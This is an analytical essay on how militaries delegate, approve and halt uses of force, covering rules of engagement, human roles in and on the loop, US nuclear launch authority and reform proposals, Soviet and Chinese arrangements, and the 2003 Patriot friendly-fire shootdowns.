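# Human approval, multi-party sign-off and the power to stop in delegated military decisions

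## How military decisions are delegated, approved and stopped

Delegating military authority means letting a subordinate, a standing rule or a machine settle a decision that a higher authority would otherwise make. Every armed force does this because a president or prime minister can decide to go to war but cannot choose each target or tell each sentry when to fire. The power to use force therefore passes down through ministers, commanders and junior officers to the person operating the weapon, and in some cases to software. Political control is the power of political leaders, civilian or otherwise, to decide whether, when and how their forces fight. How much control they keep after delegating depends on which powers they reserve for themselves.

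Authority retention means keeping a decision, or the power to reverse it, with a named person or political body while others carry out the action. One form is multi-party approval, a rule that an action may go ahead only if two or more separate people or offices consent. Another is stop authority, the recognised right and technical means to halt an action that has been authorised or has already begun. Both take time, and fast weapons leave little time for either. This makes command acceleration appealing, which means shortening the time between detecting something and acting on it, through automation or by removing approval steps.

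### From political leaders to operators

Much of this delegation happens through rules of engagement. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) gives the official American definition of these rules as directives from a competent military authority that set out when, and within what limits, forces will start or continue combat. The rules reflect policy as well as law, so a government may forbid a lawful weapon because it fears escalation or foreign opinion. One reason to write the rules in advance is that forces must be able to follow them when they can't reach a superior. Other countries also use rules of engagement, and the Sanremo *Rules of Engagement Handbook*, by Cole and others, is meant as a common reference for any nation.

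The American standing rules date from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) has released a redacted text. The Secretary of Defense approves them and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues them. Commanders adjust them with "supplemental measures". The President, the Secretary or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of all US forces in a region or for a function such as nuclear weapons) must generally consent before a restriction is loosened. Commanders at every level can tighten the rules, but they must tell the Secretary if they tighten one that the Secretary approved.

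Outside US territory, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a specific rule restricts it or reserves it for higher approval. The same document reverses this default for most operations inside the United States, where commanders must get the Secretary's approval before using a weapon or tactic that the rules do not list.

Most of these controls do not apply to self-defence. A unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent, whatever the restrictions on the mission. Officers at any level may judge that an attack is imminent, and under the rules "imminent" need not mean immediate. So even in a tightly controlled force, lower-level commanders have quite a lot of discretion.

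Predelegation is advance permission to act under stated conditions without asking again. The closest equivalent in the American rules is declaring a force hostile. Ordinarily, a unit must see a hostile act or hostile intent before it fires. Once an official with the necessary authority has declared a force hostile, units may attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement "from conduct to status". Soldiers then need to establish only that a person belongs to the declared force, not that he is threatening anyone. The official makes the declaration once, perhaps months beforehand, and it covers every engagement that follows.

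An order can delegate some authority and retain the rest. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine statement *Mission Command* (2023) gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War. An American wing at Incirlik in Turkey received three broad tasks: attack Iraq's northern air bases, tie down ground forces near the Turkish border, and strike nuclear, biological and chemical sites. Its commander, Brigadier General Lee Downer, chose the method, and the wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. The higher air headquarters kept authority over his operational plans and could assign him a specific task at any time, which it occasionally did. Under the doctrine, a commander may delegate authority but remains responsible. A related legal principle, command responsibility, makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish.

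### The case for delegation

Armed forces regard delegation as a strength. Under a philosophy called mission command, the superior states what to achieve and why, and the subordinate works out how. The U.S. Air Force traces it to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian general, who concluded that war is too confusing to direct in detail from the center. People close to the fight see things that headquarters cannot, and they can act before the enemy has adjusted. Major General Douglas Crissman, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, described the goal as "always to empower subordinate decision making".

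The case for delegation is stronger when communications may fail. The Air Force concedes that its practice in recent decades was centralised at all levels, and it doubts that this can continue against an enemy able to jam or destroy its links. It plans to scatter aircraft among many airfields and expects those units to lose contact with headquarters. Units that have not been given authority by then will be unable to act. An article in War on the Rocks applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further operator intervention once activated. It argues that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that a weapon needing a radio link for each approval would be of little use there.

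In a saturation attack, more missiles or drones arrive at once than the defenders can consider one by one. In missile defence, approving an intercept too late has the same result as refusing it. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, told the US Senate in 2020 that some of his systems had to move away from waiting for a human at each step. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes him as saying that decisions would otherwise not come "at the speed of relevance".

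The Air Force gives two examples of what happens when superiors keep too much control. In March 1994, French troops of the UN force near Bihać in Bosnia came under heavy artillery fire. Two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the request for help, but the strike needed the consent of the UN Secretary-General's envoy, who took several hours to give it while he sought a political solution with the Bosnian Serb leader. By then the crews faced bad weather and communication problems and could not easily find the guns again, and the mission failed. Many French soldiers were injured during the delay. The second example is Linebacker II, the American bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972. Planners in Omaha, Nebraska, repeatedly sent B-52s against Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude, barred the crews from evasive manoeuvres on the bomb run, and ignored what returning crews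 told them. North Vietnam shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers.

These cases support different conclusions. Linebacker II concerned how to fly a mission that political leaders had already ordered, and hardly anyone would defend Omaha's choice of turn angles. Bihać concerned whether to use force at all. The envoy was doing the job for which the second approval existed, and it is debatable whether he did it badly or the arrangement was wrong. The Air Force also limits delegation. It excludes nuclear operations and some offensive cyber and space operations, where it values uniformity over initiative, and it accepts that commanders may keep decisions to themselves to reduce strategic risk or because subordinates lack the knowledge to make them.

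### Four human roles

"Human control" can mean at least four different jobs, and a useful way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing.

| Role | When the human acts | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Before the operation: targets, area, duration, weapons | The limits already in force apply |
| Approving | Before each action | Nothing happens |
| Vetoing | After the machine or subordinate has announced the action, before it starts | The action starts |
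| Aborting | After the action has started | The action runs to its end |

A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts unless the human intervenes, using a veto, a power to abort, or both. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that a person on the loop may have only a "time-restricted veto". Every arrangement also has limits set beforehand, including those described as having no human in the loop.

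DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would scrap the loop vocabulary, partly because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. In his example, a fighter pilot directs several uncrewed aircraft by calling out pre-planned "plays". The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the whole mission. If the loop is a single shot by one of the drones, he may be on it or outside it; Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. DiNapoli's article in War on the Rocks adds that loop language suggests a continuous oversight which even ordinary weapons lack, since humans authorise force before a weapon leaves their hands. Both objections are fair, but the phrases still work if one says which action the human can approve or interrupt; otherwise they mislead. The term "autonomous weapon" has a similar problem, and Just Security's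 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticises the competing definitions that different groups use.

### Three ways to lose approval

The most visible way to remove case-by-case consent is by rule, when a government or commander decides that a class of actions no longer needs it. Examples are attacks on a force that has been declared hostile and engagements by an air-defence system that its crew has switched from manual to automatic. Whether or not the decision is wise, someone made it and usually wrote it down, so a successor can find it and withdraw it.

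Approval can also remain a formal step when the person giving it has too little time or information to make a real decision. The US Army's C-RAM gun system detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. A human operator certifies the target, so there is formally a human in the loop. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that he "just presses the button" and that such involvement nears the limits of human reaction. This is only one operator's account, but it is plausible given how briefly a mortar round is in flight.

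More time would not help a person who lacks the information to make a judgment. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that pressing a fire button when a computer indicates a target, without awareness of what is going on, is not really control. Their conditions for control include accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings in which it will operate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, adds to the problem, and Bode cites research in which it increases under pressure and stress. She says the human then risks being "ornamental". This is hard to detect from outside because the procedure, the button and the signature look unchanged.

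Earlier steps in the process can also weaken human approval. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a human to accept or reject. At a US Army trial in 2020, three such tools formed a chain. TITAN gathered and enriched data from many sources, Prometheus identified threats in those data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. A commander at the end of such a chain may have plenty of time and a real power to refuse. But earlier steps have already filtered the sensor data, labelled an object as a threat and suggested how to destroy it. If nobody reviews those steps, the commander is choosing from a list without knowing what is missing from it or how each item got there. Bode argues that attention to the human at the final step draws scrutiny away from this earlier work. The three Army tools also fall outside the Pentagon's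 directive on autonomous weapons, because none of them is itself a weapon.

The design of a system can take away people's power to intervene as well as their power to judge. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen steering system was in a backup mode that let other stations take over the steering unilaterally, and control passed to another console by accident. The crew had the authority to steer the ship away but could not work out in time which console had control. The Navy first blamed the crew, but DiNapoli cites the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the system's design made those errors more likely.

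### How many seconds a human gets

A small calculation shows how quickly approval runs out of room. It is an illustration with round, invented numbers, and describes no real system.

A radar detects a missile 30 km away, flying straight at the defenders at 1,000 metres per second. Impact is 30 seconds off. The system needs 6 seconds to establish a reliable track, and the interceptor needs 12 seconds from launch to reach the missile. What remains is the human's share:

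30 s − 6 s − 12 s = 12 s

In twelve seconds, a trained operator can look at a screen and make a simple choice, but probably cannot telephone anyone. If four missiles arrive together and one operator handles them in turn, the operator has three seconds for each.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. With detection at 18 km, the operator has no time to decide. A missile at twice the speed would arrive after 15 seconds, 3 seconds before the interceptor could meet it even if the operator approved instantly, so removing the operator would not help. But software that cuts tracking from 6 seconds to 2 raises the operator's time to 16 seconds, or 4 for each of four missiles. Command acceleration can therefore give the approver more time or less, depending largely on which step the engineers speed up and who gets the time saved.

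Now suppose that the human is on the loop. If the machine fires as soon as it has a track, at second 6, the operator has no usable veto and can only try to abort. The designers could make it hold fire until second 18, which would give the operator 12 seconds to veto. But an interceptor launched at second 6 reaches the missile at second 18, and if it misses, there is just enough time for another shot. If the machine waits for the operator, there is no time for a second shot. A commander who predelegates firing in such a case gives the people under the missile more protection, and anyone arguing for human approval has to account for that.

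### When a stop is usable

A power to halt something is worth having only if it works faster than the thing it halts. The condition is:

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit < time until the effect is irreversible

The time needed to stop is counted from when the reason for stopping first becomes visible. In the same illustration, say the machine fires at second 6 and new data immediately show that the target is friendly. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice and 5 to decide, and the command takes 1 second to arrive. The total is 10 seconds and the flight lasts 12, so the stop works with 2 seconds to spare, provided that the interceptor can receive a command to destroy itself or turn away. If it can't, nothing can be stopped after launch, and the abort button on the console is useless. A rule that the operator must first ask headquarters would also make the button useless,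 even if the equipment could carry out the command.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains a similar test in words: operators of a supervised autonomous weapon must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Roff and Moyes likewise ask for a capacity for timely intervention, and observe that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. They would let another machine intervene where humans are too slow. That may be good engineering, but the human's role is then to set limits beforehand. The same is true when a weapon has lost its radio link. Transmission time is in effect infinite, and the only stop left is a built-in one, such as an instruction to break off after a set time or outside a set area.

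Whether human control requires a means of stopping an attack is disputed. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group of academics, asked for a means of rapidly suspending or aborting any attack. DiNapoli thinks this is too narrow and out of line with what states do, and would accept a human who can understand and shape a system's outcomes. He cites the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous defences by at least 30 countries, but this is weak evidence because an operator may well be able to interrupt such a defence. He has a better argument in ordinary weapons such as artillery. Nobody can recall a shell, yet few people conclude that gunners lack control of their guns. But a shell lands within a minute or so of the decision to fire it. Being unable to stop an attack matters much more with a weapon that circles for hours in search of a target, because it may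 strike long after the facts behind its launch have changed.

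## Nuclear launch and joint command: decisions that need more than one person

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch or order it to destroy itself (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2020), so any human control has to come before launch. In the United States, a nuclear launch takes many people, each with a task the others cannot do, but only the President may order the use of nuclear weapons. This power is called sole authority, and the President needs nobody's agreement to use it.

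The US president's sole authority to order nuclear use began as a practice. In July 1945 the Secretary of War and the Army chief of staff approved the order to drop the first atomic bombs, and Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, finds little sign that President Truman took part in issuing it. The United States also needed Britain's assent under a 1943 agreement, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a web history from The President and the Bomb. Truman took control on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, when the Army chief of staff relayed the instruction that the next bomb was not to be dropped on Japan "without express authority from the President". The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy in 1948. At a hearing, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) defended sole authority on the usual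 ground of political control, saying that no general, admiral or Defense Secretary may order nuclear use because that power belongs to the elected leader.

### From the President's order to the launch

Knight-Boyle describes the procedure at length, as does Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Bruce Blair was a co-founder of Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. In response to an attack, a launch would go roughly like this:

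1. Satellites detect the heat of the enemy's missiles almost at once, and warning crews have three minutes to give a first assessment. Ground radars can confirm it about ten minutes after the enemy's launch.
2. A secure conference call connects the President with the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and with the Defense Secretary and other advisers. The President may ask all of them for advice, or none.
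3. The President picks a strike from a short menu of prepared options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase known as the football. Planners can also devise a new option, but this could take hours or days.
4. An officer in the Pentagon war room challenges the President, who answers with a code from a card called the biscuit. The code proves the President's identity and unlocks nothing.
5. The war room sends the crews a coded message of about 150 characters. It contains the war plan, the launch time, an unlock code and an authentication code. This takes a minute or two.
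6. The crews compare the authentication code with one in their safe, unlock the missiles and fire at the set time.

Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive the order, while submarines need about 15 minutes. Bombers would take about eight hours to reach the borders of their target countries.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine about half that. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the President would have less than ten minutes of this time to absorb the information and decide. Blair says it could be six minutes or less, after a briefing as short as 30 seconds. False alarms make such a short deadline dangerous. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Blair that one night he was warned of 2,200 Soviet missiles and was about to phone the President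 when he learned in another call that the warning was false.

A President who wants to strike first has no such deadline. There is no warning stage, but the steps from choosing a strike onwards work in much the same way.

### What the second person checks

The two-person rule bars anyone except the President from having sole access to a nuclear weapon or sole control over it. In a missile bunker, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. On a submarine, the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer must all take part. This multi-party approval covers only whether the message is genuine and whether the officers have followed the procedure, not whether the strike is a good idea.

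Coded locks protect the weapons even if both members of a crew go rogue. The crew cannot fire until they enter a code, which they receive only with the launch order. Blair dates these locks to 1970 on bombers, 1977 on silo missiles and 1997 on submarines. Until 1997, a submarine crew that had lost contact with higher authority was technically able to launch.

The Pentagon war room and its back-up command centres hold the unlock codes, not the President. They also hold the codes that crews use to recognise a genuine order. A matching code shows the crews that the message came from one of those centres, but they have to assume that the President authorised it.

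The voting rule for silo missiles is designed to prevent one crew from launching alone and to let the squadron fire even after an attack has destroyed some of its crews. Five crews of two officers control a squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of any two crews will launch them. If three crews refuse a valid order, the other two can still launch the missiles. Blocking a launch would require at least one officer in each of four crews to refuse, in separate bunkers, which makes conscientious refusal almost pointless.

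The crews could hardly judge the order anyway, because they sit underground and do not know why the President gave it or whether enemy missiles are on the way. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified at the 2017 hearing, said that crews presume an order from the proper authority to be legal. That is reasonable for a launch officer, but it means that the crews are not a check on the President.

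### Can anyone refuse?

Only the few senior officers who hear the President give the order could effectively refuse it. American military law requires them to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Experts on the system disagree about how much protection this duty gives.

General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a President unexpectedly called the war room and asked for a nuclear strike, the officers there would want to know why and would bring in senior advisers. He could not imagine them saying "You got it, boss". With no missiles on the way, they would have time to ask. Betts and Waxman (2018) recount in *The President and the Bomb* that, at a Senate hearing in 2017, a senator asked Kehler what would happen if the President ignored a lawyer's advice that the strike was illegal. Kehler said he would tell the President that he was not ready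 to proceed, but he did not know what would happen after that.

Blair (2020) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Loose Cannons* that the command system exists to carry out a President's order quickly, not to block it. The war room normally sends the order straight to the crews, so Strategic Command receives it at the same time as they do. Strategic Command could try to cancel the launch, but the cancellation would almost certainly come too late. The senior officer on duty in the war room is normally a colonel, so a good deal may depend on whether a colonel will argue with the President. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal.

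Kehler's confidence seems justified for the case he describes, a President who wants a nuclear war on an otherwise quiet day, but less so in a war or acute crisis. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that the system offers little protection against a President who behaves erratically in a war. Nuclear use would then seem less strange to the officers, and lawyers would already have approved the prepared options. The legal tests can also permit very destructive strikes. In Weaver's example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it would demonstrably save 170 million Americans.

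Officials have twice tried to add themselves as an extra approver. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or the Secretary of State before acting on a nuclear order. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers in the nuclear chain to call him if such an order came. Neither man had the legal power to stop a launch, and Milley later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Their instructions might have worked, but only by letting an appointed official or a general overrule the elected leader, which sole authority was supposed to prevent.

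### Eisenhower's predelegation

For much of the Cold War, sole authority was less exclusive than the term suggests, because presidents gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in February 1956, President Eisenhower asked his advisers whether an officer who saw enemy bombers on radar, about to attack him, wouldn't use every weapon he had. Two months later, Eisenhower authorised air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory.

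Broader instructions followed in 1959 and stayed secret until the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) revealed them. They allowed certain senior commanders to respond with nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union launched a major attack and there was no time or no means to reach the President. According to the Archive, these commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. At the time, early warning hardly existed, communications were poor, and a surprise attack might have left nobody able to give an order.

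Eisenhower helped draft the limits himself because he worried about giving officers too much freedom. Some power to stop an attack after launch also remained. The instructions to the Atlantic commander, reproduced in part in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told him to warn his manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. This safeguard relied on bomber crews being able to turn back, so it covered less and less of the force as missiles replaced bombers.

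In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned the new President, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the President might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left in place the instructions that allowed this. Standing orders codenamed Furtherance also required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack, even if China had nothing to do with the attack. In October 1968 all of President Johnson's advisers at a meeting on the subject urged him to revise these orders, and he did. The revised orders allowed only a conventional response to a conventional attack.

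It is unclear when predelegation ended. Knight-Boyle says that presidents eventually abolished it, and that the last formal authority, which let the North American air-defence commander use low-yield weapons, appears to have ended in 1992. But *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cites unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed. Knight-Boyle's account is later and more specific, though the details remain classified. Kehler told her that the risks had come to outweigh the benefits. Better warning and communications had also reduced the benefits.

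A reasonable argument for predelegation was that a President who knows retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. The National Security Archive concludes that presidents issued predelegation instructions partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic exchange.

### Perimeter and submarine B-59

The Soviet Union also feared a strike on its leaders, and in the mid-1980s it brought a partly automatic system called Perimeter into service. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, and Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, cites it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as an early precedent for the debate about AI in launch decisions. Most of what outsiders know about its workings comes from former Soviet officers. By their account, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then register any nuclear explosions on Soviet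 soil, and the equipment would test whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio the firing order to the surviving missiles.

The duty officers kept a human in the loop, but it is unclear how much they had left to decide. They would have known little beyond the sensor data, and their superiors had put them there to retaliate. The argument for the system is the same as for predelegation, that leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real.

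A better-known case of a Soviet officer said to have refused comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 American destroyers cornered the diesel submarine B-59 and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, it was extremely hot on board and the crew had no contact with Moscow. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo and the political officer agreed, but the rules required the consent of three officers and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, withheld his.

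The witnesses tell it differently. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board, recalled that Savitsky thought war might have broken out and ordered his men to get the torpedo ready. But in Orlov's account, published in 2002, the captain then controlled his temper, talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov describes neither a vote nor a lone refusal. Arkhipov, speaking in 1997, said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over the submarine and fired past it. A captain who took this for an attack might have dived and fired back.

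It is also unclear what the rules were. Some officers of the flotilla remembered permission to use the torpedo if the Americans holed their hull, while others remembered that only Moscow could release it. These recollections date from decades later and don't establish that a three-man rule prevented a nuclear war, but they do suggest that Arkhipov's presence helped. He was chief of staff of the submarine brigade, equal in rank to the captain, and happened to be travelling in that boat. Unlike an American missile officer, he could see and hear the same things as the captain, so he had grounds for an opinion.

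### China's dual command

China builds a second decision-maker into ordinary command. In the People's Liberation Army, the armed wing of the Communist Party, units from the regiment upwards have a commander and a political commissar of equal standing. Both belong to the unit's Party committee, which makes major decisions collectively. The commander then runs military operations, while the commissar handles personnel, discipline and political work. The main purpose of this arrangement is to stop an officer from using his troops against the Party's wishes, and any mistakes it catches are a by-product. Unlike American launch crews, however, the commander and commissar discuss the substance of a decision.

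Foreign analysts have long suspected that the arrangement would be slow in battle, especially on a ship, where a captain and a commissar who disagree may have only minutes to settle it. Chinese rules allow for this by letting the two leaders act at once in an emergency and report to the committee afterwards. In practice, the commander usually leads on operational matters. There is little evidence of how well the arrangement works in battle, because China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and exercises don't reliably show how two people will share a decision in combat.

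Some Chinese military writers expect AI to bring a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to follow. If they are right, a committee would fall behind sooner than a single commander. The Party committee would then probably approve plans and limits beforehand and leave the engagement to others. The same technology could instead help the Party's leaders watch distant units more closely, reducing their need for a commissar on the spot.

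The Central Military Commission, the Party's highest military body, controls China's nuclear weapons from the top, and none of this applies directly to them. Other countries follow no common pattern, though almost all nuclear states claim some form of two-person rule, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In France the president alone can order a launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, whereas in Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes. It is unclear whether all three must agree.

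### Proposals to add approvers in the United States

American reformers want someone besides the President to consider whether a nuclear strike is justified. The Arms Control Association reports that most would let the President retaliate alone and would require others to approve only first use, when the United States is not already under nuclear attack.

Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, made the best-known proposal for approval within the government. *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) would require two certifications before a first strike. The Defense Secretary or a stand-in would certify that the order came from the President, and the Attorney General or a stand-in would certify that it was legal. The requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack".

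They present this partly as a way to strengthen the President's control. They argue that officers might now carry out a reckless order without question or refuse a justified one because it looked irrational. Certificates would give officers a lawful reason to refuse the reckless order and reassurance about the justified one. The Defense Secretary's check would also help against a false order injected by a hacker or a rogue aide. The crews could not detect such an order if the codes matched.

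Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would give the decision to Congress instead. Their bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would forbid spending federal money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and the declaration expressly authorises the strike. They argue that a nuclear first strike is plainly an act of war and that the Constitution gives only Congress the power to declare war.

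The bill defines first use as any nuclear attack made before the Defense Secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the President "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. Taken literally, this definition would bar the President from retaliating without authorisation from Congress until both officials had confirmed the strike, even if one of them was dead. It is also unclear whether missiles still in flight count as a strike. The sponsors presumably did not mean to limit retaliation in this way, but a military lawyer would have to ask whether the bill does so.

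A third approach, in a bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025, would have the Defense Secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal.

### Speed, deterrence and the constitution

In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019), the political scientist Rachel Whitlark sets out the case against both main proposals. She argues that one person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress, and that even two cabinet officers would add delay. Betts and Waxman answer that their proposal makes an exception for enemy attacks, when delay would matter. *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that a decision is rarely needed within minutes, and that the vast majority of scenarios would leave time to consult several people.

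This is a good answer for a strike that a President plans over days. It is weaker when an enemy attack seems imminent but has not begun, such as when a North Korean missile appears ready to launch. Blair, who favours reform, concedes that the Markey-Lieu bill might restrict the President too much in such a case. The exemption that Betts and Waxman propose does not solve this problem either. Knight-Boyle points out that officials would first have to agree on whether "conditions of enemy attack" existed, and that this argument could use up the time available to act.

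The approvers might also be unreachable. Blair reports that when missile launches set off emergency conferences, in exercises and real incidents, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined. An approver who cannot be reached blocks the order just as a refusal would. Stand-ins would reduce the problem, provided everyone knew who they were and the crews could recognise their certificates.

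Whitlark's argument about deterrence rests on the always/never dilemma, which is that nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority wants them and must never work otherwise. If Congress might hesitate, an enemy could doubt the "always" and take more risks. Allies who rely on American protection might reconsider whether to build their own nuclear weapons. She also doubts that today's divided Congress would authorise a nuclear strike even with unlimited time. These objections count more against Markey and Lieu's bill than against Betts and Waxman's proposal, because a declaration of war that expressly authorised a nuclear strike would publicly warn the enemy, whereas two officials could sign their certificates in secret. Supporters of the bill could reply that it is meant to make first use very difficult. Nobody has evidence of how an enemy would respond to either change, so both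 sides are reasoning from theory.

The constitutional dispute starts from two clauses, one giving Congress the power to declare war and one making the President commander-in-chief. A legal paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative finds little question that a President may answer a nuclear attack without asking Congress. It is less clear whether a President may use nuclear weapons first, and Whitlark notes that judges have been wary of ruling on war powers. Betts and Waxman expect strong objections that their scheme interferes with the commander-in-chief, and would defend it as a way to make sure the President's real orders reach the forces. They would prefer that the executive branch adopt it voluntarily. Blair suggests that Congress could encourage this by withholding money for new nuclear weapons until the executive branch does so.

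Knight-Boyle raises two further objections to giving the Defense Secretary a say. It would give an unelected official a veto over the elected President, and it would be a weak check because the President appoints that official. She may be right about either, but hardly about both at once, because the veto threatens presidential power only if the secretary is willing to refuse, and that willingness would make the check a real one. Whether a secretary would refuse depends on the person, as it did with Schlesinger.

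Other reformers want to give the President more time rather than involve more people in the decision. William Perry, a former Defense Secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert and give up the option of launching on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when crews switch them back on, and that two countries with missiles off alert might race to restore them in a crisis. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, describes a proposal under which the President would order retaliation during an attack but delay its execution to a set hour. The President could cancel the order during that delay, which American missiles do not now allow. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because of doubts about deterrence and the confidence of allies, and she sees little chance that the bills to restrict a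 first strike will pass.

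## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on supervising automatic systems

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the three airmen aboard. In both cases the computer wrongly reported an incoming missile and the soldiers in charge believed it. Some later writing, including Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, dates the shootdowns to 2004.

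A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control van and several missile launchers. Two soldiers sit at screens in the van, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The computer classifies each object in the sky and shows the result as an icon.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator is in the loop and must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and has a veto. In both modes, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, says that its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic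 mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for a human to direct.

### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 02:48 local time as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The fullest public account is the Royal Air Force inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be heading straight for them. They sent an electronic challenge, received no reply and fired. Their rules of engagement permitted this as self-defence, and US investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

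Several safeguards had already failed by then:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered the many types available worldwide and not just those Iraq might have. A descending Tornado fitted it.
- The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers such challenges with a code, had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
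- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft.
- The planners who wrote the return route had not taken the Patriots' positions into account.

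The inquiry found that the navigator had not disabled the IFF, either by accident or on purpose. Some early press reports had blamed the airmen for leaving it switched off.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably better, because the inquiry had witness statements and exchanged information with the American investigators, though the two figures may measure different intervals. The crew might have managed a radio call to headquarters in a minute, but could not have done so in ten seconds.

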